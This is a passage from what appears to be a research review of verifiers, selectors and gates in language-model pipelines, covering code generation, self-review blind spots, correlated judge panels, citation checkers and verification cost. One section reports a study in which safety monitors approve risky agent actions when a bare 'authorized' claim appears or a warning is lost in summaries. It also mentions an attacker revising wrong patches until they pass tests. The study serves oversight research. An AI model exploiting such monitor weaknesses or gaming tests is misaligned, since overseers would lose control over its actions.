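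The loop's gain over a single attempt is harder to interpret because it could come from the extra attempts rather than the error messages, and McAndrews did not compare the loop with fresh attempts checked by the same tests. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that allow this comparison for a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Both columns below rely on the benchmark's own tests.

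| Benchmark | At least one of ten fresh attempts is right | Right after ten rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 46.4% | 63.8% |
| Quantum programming (Qiskit) | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| LeetCode puzzles | 28.6% | 72.1% |

Feedback beat fresh attempts by 4 to 44 points, so at least for this model the content of the messages mattered a great deal.

### Programs that run and are still wrong

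*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs written by models compile (a computer can translate them into a form it can run) but still do the wrong thing. The programs were for the controllers that run industrial machines. These controllers work in repeated scans, each of which reads the inputs, runs the program and sets the outputs. On each of the benchmark's 301 tasks, an evaluator compares every output with that of a reference program after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of generating programs, 84.0% of the programs compiled and 72.1% behaved correctly.

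The results also give a false-accept rate (α) for the compiler. Of the programs that models wrote in a single attempt, 84.9% compiled and 74.6% were right. So 25.4% were wrong, and 10.3% were wrong but still compiled, which gives α = 0.41. When each model had five attempts and could repair compiler errors, 94.9% of the final programs compiled and 81.7% were right, so α rose to 0.72. It rose because the repairs had already removed many of the errors the compiler could detect, which is Han's survivorship effect again, and not because the compiler had become worse.

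A test of the final output can be weak even with a perfect reference to compare it with. Among single attempts by five of the models, 157 programs ran to the end but behaved wrongly at some point. Checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. One program by GPT-4o was supposed to shift four bits by one place, but it assigned the outputs in the wrong order, so the new bit overwrote all four. The program still compiled and ran to the end, and its final outputs were right because a later reset hid the mistake.

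### Votes, tests and models as selectors

A selector must return one of its candidates, whereas a gate can reject them all. Generating more candidates raises the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate. Among those tasks, only a better selector can raise the share in which the system picks a correct one.

Vote-based selection runs all the candidate programs on the same inputs and picks the one whose outputs agree most with the others. In the table example, it picks 124%. Test-based selection picks the program that passes the most tests. Usually no official tests exist, so a model has to write them. In model-based selection, a model reads the candidates and picks the best one.

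Menet and colleagues treat votes and tests as two ways to estimate the chance that a program is correct. Both have a strict and a soft version. In a strict vote, two programs count as alike only if they agree on every test, while a soft vote uses the share of tests on which they agree.

Suppose that two programs agree on a share μ of all possible tests, and the selector tries m of them at random. The strict measure is 1 with probability μ^m and otherwise 0, and the soft measure averages μ. Dividing the square of each average by its variance gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

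soft: mμ/(1 − μ)  strict: μ^m/(1 − μ^m)

With μ = 0.8 and ten tests, the soft ratio is 40 and the strict one is 0.12. The strict measure is nearly always 0, so it hardly distinguishes close programs from those with nothing in common. Menet and colleagues prove that the soft ratio is always at least m² times as large as the strict one. The soft measure is therefore steadier, but it isn't guaranteed to favour the right program. In their experiments, the strict scores tracked correctness slightly better overall, but the soft scores usually led to better choices.

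In one of these experiments, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote ten programs and ten sets of tests for each quantum programming task. A program chosen at random was correct 42.0% of the time. Choosing by votes on the programs' behaviour raised this to 47–48%. Choosing the program that passed the most test sets in full gave 48.5%, and choosing by a softer score, the share of tests passed, gave 54.1%. The same model gained much less on BigCodeBench-Hard, where a soft combination of votes and tests raised accuracy from 37.2% to 38.2%.

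### What self-written tests add to a pool of programs

The clearest test of a selector comes from CycleGen, the system that Chen, Hu and colleagues built for their controller tasks. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the task and writes up to six test cases, each with a sequence of inputs and the outputs it expects.
2. In a separate context, without seeing the tests, the same model writes five programs.
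3. Each program that doesn't compile gets one repair attempt, based on the compiler's messages.
4. The system runs the tests on every program that compiles. It ranks the programs first by whether they complete all the runs, then by the number of cases passed, then by how few outputs are wrong. The earliest program wins a tie.

The ablations reuse the same programs and tests. The results cover 2,408 combinations of task and model.

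| Version | Right | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 74.63% | 1,929 |
| Five programs, first that compiles | 79.94% | 9,740 |
| Five programs, chosen by tests | 81.02% | 16,015 |
| Five programs with repair, first that compiles | 81.69% | 11,922 |
| Five programs with repair, chosen by tests | 83.31% | 18,197 |

The last two rows differ only in the selector. Selecting with tests corrected 49 outcomes and made ten wrong, for a net gain of 1.62 points. It also increased token use by 53%, or about 390,000 extra tokens for each additional correct program. Repair used far fewer tokens for a similar gain, adding 1.75 points for about 2,200 tokens per task when the system took the first program that compiled.

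The increase from 74.63% to 79.94% depends on both the larger pool and the compiler check. The first of the five programs is the same one that the single-program version returns, so without the compiler, a system that took the first program would still score 74.63%, however many others it had generated. The pool supplied the alternatives, and the compiler provided a basis for choosing among them.

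Even with five programs, the main problem was a lack of right ones. CycleGen failed on 402 outcomes, and in 327 of them no candidate had been right. Of the other 75, six right programs had broken the task's rules for inputs and outputs, which left 69 that the selector missed:

- In 28 cases, the tests preferred a wrong program because it passed more cases or had fewer wrong outputs.
- In 15 cases, the programs tied. In 13 of these, the right and wrong programs gave identical outputs on every scored test, so only new inputs could have separated them.
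- In 16 cases, the tests did not run properly.
- In ten cases, there was no usable set of tests.

Generating eight programs instead of five raised the share of pools with a correct program from 86.4% to 87.6%, but it did not help the selector. CycleGen's score fell by four outcomes, and it used 39% more tokens.

A smaller check on 24 tasks shows why CycleGen uses its tests to rank programs and never to reject them. The tests predicted the right outputs for 84% of scans. But only 75 of 138 test sets accepted the reference program, which is correct by definition, so a gate requiring every test to pass would have rejected it 46% of the time. When the researchers planted small faults in the reference programs, the test sets that had accepted the original caught 73% of the faults.

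A strict gate in another system did reject many correct programs. Chen, Hu and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC, which has its own verifier, and ran it with GPT-4o on the same tasks. The system wrote 138 correct programs. Its gate accepted 69 of them, along with 6 incorrect ones, and rejected 42. The other 27 correct programs had no up-to-date verdict.

### When the task description is ambiguous

CycleGen keeps the tests and the programs in separate contexts, but the same model writes both from the same description. If the model misreads the task, it can make the same error in both, and the wrong program will then pass the wrong test.

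Menet and colleagues turn this into a limit on what feedback can achieve. They split the quality of a solution into a part that running code can reveal, such as how a library behaves, and a hidden part that depends on what the user meant. Their model of repeated revision then bounds the average shortfall from the best solution over T rounds:

average shortfall ≤ β√(Γ/T) + Δ

Γ measures the total uncertainty about how the code will behave, and β depends on the number of possible solutions (it is unrelated to the true-accept rate). The first term shrinks as the rounds continue if Γ levels off. The second term, Δ, is the loss due to an ambiguous description, and running more code does not reduce it. The bound assumes that a model proposes each solution with the same probability that it assigns to that solution being the best. The team has only indirect evidence for this assumption.

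To estimate Δ, the team compared Qwen3-235B's final accuracy when it revised its programs using the official tests and when it used its own tests. The gap was 31 points on BigCodeBench-Hard, 16 on quantum programming and about zero on LeetCode, whose task descriptions usually include sample inputs and outputs. A separate experiment with a different model found a gap of 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified.

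Such a gap can come from ambiguity, but also from a model writing bad tests for a clear task. On the same descriptions, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 improved a lot with official tests but hardly at all with their own.

Adding examples to the quantum programming tasks raised Qwen's self-testing gain from 3.2 to 7.1 points. This supports the theory, but the examples came from the official tests, so they gave the model some information about how it would be scored.

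A live system, which can't measure Δ this way, can estimate it from how often its latest solutions behave identically. These estimates were 27 and 12 points, compared with 31 and 16 from the official tests. If the estimate is high, the system could ask the user a question before retrying further.

### Selectors that learn

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters for GenSelect, a method in which a model reads all the candidate solutions, compares them and gives the number of the best one. They rewarded the model for picking a correct solution. Each training problem had between 2 and 16 candidates, of which at least one but no more than half were correct, so that the choice was never trivial.

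On 30 problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition, a generator with 8 billion parameters was right 69.2% of the time. At least one of eight attempts was right on 86.7% of the problems. The small selector reached 72.9% before training and 78.3% afterwards, as good as an untrained selector almost five times its size. But a majority vote reached 76.7%, which is only half a problem below the trained selector. The selector had a clearer advantage on another competition, HMMT 2025, with a weaker generator. Majority voting did no better than a single attempt (25.0%), while the trained selector reached 36.3%.

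Training helped less with code. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the tests used to label the training examples were less reliable than the checks on maths answers, and that comparing programs requires attention to more details. Voting on the final answer doesn't work for code, because two programs can do the same thing with different code.

*Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* uses a selector to choose between two answers, one from a generated program and one from a model that reasons in words. The selector predicts which to use from the table and the question alone, without access to either answer. It is therefore a router rather than a verifier, and it cannot detect an implausible answer such as 124%.

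Routing works here because the two methods fail on different questions. For example, the model that reasons in words correctly added six attendance figures to get 5,532, but then divided by six and got 918.67 instead of 922, an error a program wouldn't make. On the test set, both methods were right on 2,783 questions, only the program on 315, and only the model that reasons in words on 768. The better method scored 81.7% alone, and the selector raised this to 84.3%. A perfect selector would have reached about 89% based on these counts, or 87.5% based on the selector's reported mistakes. The selector's size hardly mattered, since one with 0.6 billion parameters still reached 83.6%.

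The next table compares how much of the available improvement each selector achieved. The starting point for CycleGen is the first program that compiles. For the table selector it is the better of the two methods, and for the other selectors it is a single attempt.

| Selector | Start | With selector | Perfect selector | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGen's own tests | 81.7% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 34% |
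| Table-answer selector | 81.7% | 84.3% | 89.0% | 36% |
| Majority vote, AIME 2025 | 69.2% | 76.7% | 86.7% | 43% |
| Trained small selector, AIME 2025 | 69.2% | 78.3% | 86.7% | 52% |
| Trained small selector, code | 55.8% | 56.5% | 67.0% | 7% |
| Untrained larger selector, code | 55.8% | 58.3% | 67.0% | 22% |

These selectors fell well short of a perfect one, most of all with code, as did Zou and colleagues' judges of finished software fixes.

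### Checking sentences with programs

The writing stage can introduce a false statement even when the selected program is right. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to catch such statements. Four open models wrote about 20 statements for each of 100 small synthetic tables, such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired." Each model then wrote a Python function to check each of its own statements. It saw the statements and the column names but not the values, so it couldn't repeat a number it had misread. Running the function on the table gave a verdict of true or false.

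People then judged the statements for 30 tables per model, or 2,400 statements in all. They agreed with the programs on 91.2%. Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that the program had rejected, and 39 were false ones that it had passed. The published percentages are enough to work out both error rates for each model, and what would happen if a system deleted every statement that its program rejected:

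| Model | Statements that are true | False ones passed (α) | True ones passed (β) | True after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 12% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% | 3% | 90% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.3% | 4% | 96% | 99.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.5% | 5% | 98% | 99.8% |

The last column is a projection, because Eida and colleagues used the programs to score the models and did not test the programs as a gate. Still, these are very good rates for a verifier that comes from the same model as the text. The α values for the two GPT-OSS models are uncertain because they rest on only 46 and 21 false statements.

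Few false statements passed the model's checking programs, which is evidence against a strong overlap between the programs' mistakes and those in the model's sentences. A likely reason is that the model had to count and compare rows without running code when it wrote the sentences, while the programs did so exactly. Most of the programs' mistakes were of a different kind and led them to reject true statements. Some programs treated "most" as "all", and others marked "X or Y" as false when only one held. In at least eight cases, the program reported that no row violated the statement but still returned "false", an error that a simple consistency rule could catch.

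The study can't settle the question because no model checked another model's statements. The direct test would be to swap the checkers and see whether α falls. RePanda offers a rough comparison, since it checks claims it didn't write. Chegini and colleagues tested it on 300 true and 300 altered claims, and it passed 85.7% of the true ones and 11.7% of the false ones. Its α is almost the same as that of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size checking its own statements. But the match may be a coincidence, because RePanda had special training and the false claims were planted. On the same claims, TAPEX, an older model that judges a claim without writing a program, passed 59% of both the true and the false ones, so its β/α is 1 and it would be useless as a gate.

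A program that checks sentences against a table also has limits that error rates on simple tables don't reveal. It can't judge a sentence that cites a document, which needs a verifier that reads the source. It removes false statements without making the rest informative, and GPT-OSS-20B kept its accuracy high partly by relying heavily on "all" statements. It can also make the same mistake as the writer if both lack the same information. For example, a model given only the column names of the sales table could easily check "Sales more than doubled" with a program that counts the total row and passes the sentence. The synthetic tables couldn't reveal this error because each had 15 ordinary records and no total row.

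## Measurements of how often verifiers are wrong

Even a well-placed gate catches few errors if its verifier misses the same errors that the generator makes. The extreme case is a model that reviews its own work.

### Models that check their own work

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook errors because they can't recognise them or because the errors are in their own text. The test plants the same error in two places. In one version it is in the user's message, and in the other it is in the first part of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the error only in the first version had the knowledge to correct it in the second. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

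1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

A model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, because it corrects 65% fewer. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites this figure as the share of models' own errors that survive self-checking, but it is a relative drop measured on planted errors. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore helps much less with natural errors, perhaps because the models lack the knowledge to recognise most of them.

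The blind spot matters most when a stage has to fix its mistakes within a single reply. A self-critique gate usually runs as a separate call that receives the output as input, and models did better in the test under that condition. Within a single reply, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot even without this prompt.

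Such models may still gain little from a separate self-review. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge their own and one another's solutions. They measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the full set. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own solutions, larger when it judged those of related models, and largest when it judged those of models from other families. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving, since phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions but only 1% to 2% of those from two older families.

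These results favour a verifier from a different family than the generator, but part of the advantage may come from differences in model strength. When a strong model judges other families, many of the solutions come from weaker models, which leave more room for improvement. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the verifier's own solutions resembled the generator's. This is more direct evidence for shared mistakes, though similar models may also be similarly strong.

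### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer.

The standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth is

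effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited panel with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error rates from the votes, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges on the four datasets tested.

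Some of the "errors" on this task are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate task with clearer answers, choosing the better of two replies.

Kohli found that model family made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues because the two studies address different decisions. Lu and colleagues compared a model's review of its own work with a review by another developer's model, while Kohli measured what further outside judges add to the first. Together, the studies support replacing self-review with one outside judge, but not using a large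 panel.

The value of adding a second judge therefore depends on how many of the first judge's missed errors it catches, and a different brand name is a poor guide to that.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Several recent studies suggest that a verifier gets worse when the generator improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models as both generators and verifiers. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false-accept rate α rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

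Suppose the weaker generator is right 50% of the time, the stronger one is right 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from both. A gate would then raise the weaker generator's accuracy to 75%, but the stronger one's only to 91%.

Weaker models' wrong solutions more often contained visible slips, such as self-contradictions. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which gives a verifier fewer signs of an error. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern on very hard maths problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

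A good verifier helps a weak generator more than a strong one, which is useful for designers on a budget. On one group of problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points.

The rate of false rejections depends more on the problem than on the generator. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' experiments rejected 0.6% of correct solutions in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A model used as a gate is therefore most likely to discard correct answers on hard problems, where it is hardest to generate another correct one.

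These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates won't apply to current ones. The measurement of α needs repeating whenever the generator changes, because an upgrade can weaken an unchanged gate.

### Executable checks have errors too

A program doesn't reason the way a language model does, so using one as the verifier is an obvious way to address correlated mistakes. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey compared the two kinds of verifier on MATH-500. A rule-based answer checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

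Most rule-based answer checkers compare an answer with a known one, so they suit training and testing better than live questions. They are also sensitive to format. In an audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. A designer can easily find this fault by testing the checker on right answers in several formats before using it.

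Software tests are available in some live systems, but they tend to err in the other direction, by accepting incorrect code. In one study, an automated attacker repeatedly revised patches known to be wrong to get them past the tests, and succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified. That is a worst case, since ordinary generators don't search for gaps in the tests. Adding stricter tests doesn't automatically help. When models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

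Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. The remaining errors therefore arise in translating the problem into a formal statement, so a further check should go there.

Several model judges accepted answers that consisted only of a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of such answers and GPT-4o wrongly accepted 14.6%. A program that rejects answers without content would remove these cases before they reached the judge.

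### How many alarms are right

When wrong outputs are rare, most of a verifier's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose 10% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a verifier catches 90% of the wrong ones and flags 10% of the correct ones. It catches 90 of the 100 wrong outputs and flags 90 of the 900 correct ones, so only half of its 180 alarms are right.

If w is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

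share of alarms that are right = w(1 − α) / [w(1 − α) + (1 − w)(1 − β)].

The same verifier, with α = 0.10 and β = 0.90, gives very different results at other base rates:

| Wrong outputs | Caught per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |

Each gate that removes wrong outputs also makes the next gate's flags less reliable. In the 10% case, the first gate passes 810 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones. A second gate with the same rates and independent errors would flag 9 of the wrong outputs and 81 of the correct ones, so only one flag in ten would be right.

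Whether false alarms matter depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it generates a new answer, and each attempt is right 90% of the time, false alarms add some work, but 98.8% of the accepted answers are right. If it gives no answer, it loses 90 correct outputs to remove 90 wrong ones. If a person reviews the alarms, half of the reviews find no error.

### Citation checkers and the use of outside evidence

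Citation checking shows how much base rates and external evidence matter. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are real and the rest have faults such as an invented paper, a wrong venue or another paper's authors. The next table shows results for 1,119 of the entries. Its last column assumes that 2% of citations are faulty, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference papers, though the true rate is uncertain. In that column, the figures for GPT-5.1 with searches and for the two-stage system come from applying the formula above to the published rates.

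| Verifier | Faulty entries caught | Real entries flagged | Alarms that are right at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the paper's identifier (DOI) | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater (rules and databases) | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
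| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

Access to databases did not make GPT-5.1's flags more reliable. The model tended to flag an entry when one database had no record of it, but every database lacks some real papers. To isolate this problem, Kim and colleagues applied fixed rules to searches of three databases. Flagging entries missing from at least one database caught 83.5% of the faulty entries, but 72.9% of the real ones were flagged too. Flagging only entries missing from all three reduced false flags to 4.9% but caught just 25.1% of the faulty entries, because a real title with the wrong authors or venue still produces a match.

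The team's own program, bibtex-updater, applies the stricter rule and also checks whether the entry contradicts the record. Its results are good evidence that external sources help when the verifier treats a missing record as uncertain and a contradictory one as a fault. The exact figures are probably too favourable, because the team developed the program alongside the benchmark.

In the two-stage system, bibtex-updater decides 882 entries and sends the other 237 to a language model that can use search tools. Kim and colleagues present this as a remedy for the false alarms, but nearly all of the benefit came from the first stage's ability to recognise real papers. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged only two of the 237 entries valid, and the scoring in the table counts the 84 it left undecided as faulty. Flagging all 237 without using a model would therefore have changed only two verdicts.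 On a second set of entries, the two-stage system flagged 5.8% of the real ones, so about a quarter of its alarms would be correct at the 2% base rate.

Whether a verifier is worth using depends on how common faults are, how serious a missed fault is and how much time reviewers have. If 2% of entries were faulty, a reviewer would check about nine of Opus 4.7's alarms for each fault found, and 25 of GPT-5.1's. If 10% were faulty, the reviewer would check only two or three of Opus's alarms per fault. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a verifier with few false alarms for conferences with limited reviewing time, and one that catches more faults where faults are common or a miss is serious.

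The verifier whose alarms are most often right isn't always the best choice. Among 1,000 citations with 20 faults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise 58 alarms and find 9.5 faults, while Opus would raise 169 and find 18. Choosing Opus means about 13 extra reviews for each additional fault found, which may be worthwhile if a false citation could embarrass the author.

These rates vary too much to copy into a design. Between May and September 2026, the share of real entries that Opus flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4% in repeated runs of the benchmark. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of real entries on papers from 2024 and 2025, many too recent for its training data. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Anyone who uses a model as a gate needs to test it regularly on a fixed set of correct outputs.

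### When a warning gets lost between stages

A correct verdict can have no effect if it doesn't reach the stage that should act on it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied this with safety monitors, which are models that approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. The main test used 40 actions that are acceptable only with permission, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each monitor received the actions in four versions: with no mention of permission, with a claim of permission marked "UNVERIFIED" and attributed to another agent, with the bare statement "this action is authorized", and with that statement marked "VERIFIED".

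The table shows how often five of the eleven monitors approved the actions. For the open models, the figures are average probabilities of approval.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
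| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

For the first four monitors, losing the warning had almost the same effect as verifying the claim. This is partly because the statement without its warning doesn't show that anyone had doubts. Qwen2.5-3B failed differently, by treating even an unverified claim as permission.

Hu then examined how often ordinary processing removes the warning. Across 60 summaries, models lost it in 10% to 13% of cases. Models that compressed notes for later use lost it in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. In a full pipeline with a summariser and a memory stage, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 0% to 5% when the warning was intact.

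The pipeline also changed the length and tone of the text, so Hu tested whether restoring the label would reverse the increase in approval. For each monitor, Hu added "UNVERIFIED, requester-reported" to the end of 15 notes that had lost the warning. Approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but stayed well above its level with the original warning. The loss of the label therefore explains part of the increase, though the sample is small and a label at the end may have less effect than one next to the claim.

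Where a summary mentions the lack of verification seems to matter. When Hu used a better summariser, the summaries kept wording about the claim's status in 98% of cases instead of 59%, yet two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated first that the action was authorised and mentioned the lack of verification only at the end. Instructing the monitors to reject unverified claims was also unreliable. It removed the effect in two Qwen models, made it worse in a smaller one, and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests.

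Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as a separate data field that every stage passes on unchanged. An ordinary program could then read the field and block the action if the claim is unverified, so the result would not depend on how a model words or reads a summary. The experiments support the diagnosis, but Hu did not build or test this remedy. It would also need a stage that can verify claims. With the warning intact, the three monitors in the pipeline test also refused 47% to 100% of the safe requests, so preserving the label would prevent many wrong approvals but would not identify which requests should be approved.

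## Measurements of cost and delay

The placement calculations gave every stage and every check a price of 1. Measured prices vary far more. A check can be almost free or cost fifty times as much as the output it judges, and it is only one of five costs that a gate can bring:

- the check itself, which runs on right and wrong outputs alike
- extra candidates, if the gate compares alternatives
- retries after a rejection, including rejections of correct outputs
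- later work that the system discards because it built on the rejected output
- waiting, if later stages can't start before the verdict.

In the three-stage example, the gate on the whole result adds 2.2 units per answer, of which 1.3 are for checks and 0.9 for repeated stages. Extra candidates matter more for coding agents. In a preliminary test, Zou and colleagues had an agent's own model write three candidate actions at every step and then judge them. The runs became 18% shorter, so writing the actions cost only 1.15 times as much as an unchecked run. Judging them added 1.01 times the cost of an unchecked run, for a total of 2.16.

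### The price of one verifier

Ro and colleagues measured how much time and cost a single verifier adds to a single output. In the worst cases, instruction-following tasks took 28.9 times as long with the check as without it, and programming tasks cost 53.2 times as much.

The multiples are high partly because a small, cheap model produced the unchecked output and one of the verifiers used a much larger model as its critic. The multiple is small when a small model checks a large one, as in Zou and colleagues' system.

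Ro and colleagues ran these models on their own server and estimated the cost as

cost = price per GPU-hour × number of GPUs × tokens / (tokens per hour at full speed × average utilisation).

The server has eight GPUs and costs $13.60 an hour, so the four GPUs that run the large critic cost $6.80 an hour. If the critic can process 1,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $1.89 when the server is always busy and $3.78 when it is busy half the time. A designer should therefore measure the ratio on the actual system instead of copying it from a paper.

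Spending more on a verifier did not reliably improve accuracy, and some checks made results worse. As an example, the table compares the accuracy of two ways to use several sampled answers, both with the same 8-billion-parameter model. In one, the model writes a new answer that reflects the majority. In the other, it picks one of the existing answers, which takes a single token.

| Benchmark | No check | Writes a new answer | Picks an answer |
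|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about texts) | 59.0% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions about texts) | 74.5% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| GTA (use of tools) | 65.8% | 50.4% | 67.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 60.8% | 65.9% | 69.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.5% | 52.0% | 57.4% |

Picking an existing answer was cheaper and more accurate than writing a new one on all five benchmarks. Ro and colleagues describe the newly written answers as higher in quality, which contradicts their own figures. A model that writes a new answer can add mistakes, as McAndrews's refiners did when they rewrote working programs.

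### Weighing accuracy against cost

To choose among verifiers, Ro and colleagues give each one a utility:

utility = accuracy gain − λ × cost

The factor λ is the minimum accuracy gain required for each unit of cost. Suppose verifier A adds 6 percentage points for 2 units and verifier B adds 9 points for 12 units. If λ is 0.5 points per unit, A has a utility of 5 and B has a utility of 3. If λ is 0.1, A has a utility of 5.8 and B has a utility of 7.8. The two are equal at λ = 0.3, because B adds 3 more points than A for 10 more units.

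A designer can calculate λ from the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of computing. If a wrong answer costs $2, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents per task. If a unit of computing costs 1 cent, it has to add half a point of accuracy to break even, so λ = 0.5 and A is the better choice.

Sherlock's selector uses a small language model to convert a task's instructions into numbers, then feeds them to a classifier trained on recorded gains and costs. The selector achieved higher accuracy at lower cost than a fixed table with one verifier per type of task. Verification also cost 26.0% less than with AFlow, which searches for good workflows by trial and error.

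The utility has no term for delay, so a cheap but slow verifier can score highest even when a user is waiting. It also counts the gain on the stage's own task, which may add little to the final result if later stages would have corrected the error anyway. Sherlock accounts for a stage's influence on the final result separately, by choosing where to verify before it chooses the verifiers.

### Running later stages during the check

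Much of the wait for verification is unnecessary. Ro and colleagues compared outputs before and after verification, and most verifiers left well over half of them unchanged on instruction-following, maths and programming tasks. Tool use was the exception, with some verifiers leaving only 10% to 13% unchanged.

Sherlock therefore uses speculative execution, a technique also used in computer processors. It runs the verifier in the background while the next stages work with the unchecked output. Sherlock keeps that work unless the verifier changes the output, in which case it rolls back by discarding everything built on the old version and rerunning those stages with the new one.

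Suppose a check takes 4 seconds, the next two stages take 2 and 3 seconds, and the check has an 80% chance of accepting the output. Running both stages after the check takes 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 seconds in total. If the first stage instead runs during the check, it finishes before the verdict. When the check accepts the output, only the second stage remains, so the total is 4 + 3 = 7 seconds. When the check rejects it, both stages have to run after the check, and the total is still 9 seconds.

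| Method | Output stands (80%) | Output changes (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the check | 9 s | 9 s | 9.0 s |
| Run the first stage ahead | 7 s | 9 s | 7.4 s |
| Run both stages ahead | 5 s | 9 s | 5.8 s |

Running the first stage before the verdict saves 1.6 seconds on average, but the system discards that stage's work one time in five. Sherlock would not start the second stage early, because it runs ahead only with stages that can finish before the verdict, and the two stages together take 5 seconds, longer than the 4 seconds available. Starting the second stage early as well would save another 1.6 seconds on average, but the system would discard up to 4 seconds of work instead of 2 when the output changes.

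The expected waste is

(1 − m) × (cost of the stages run ahead + cost of any checks on them),

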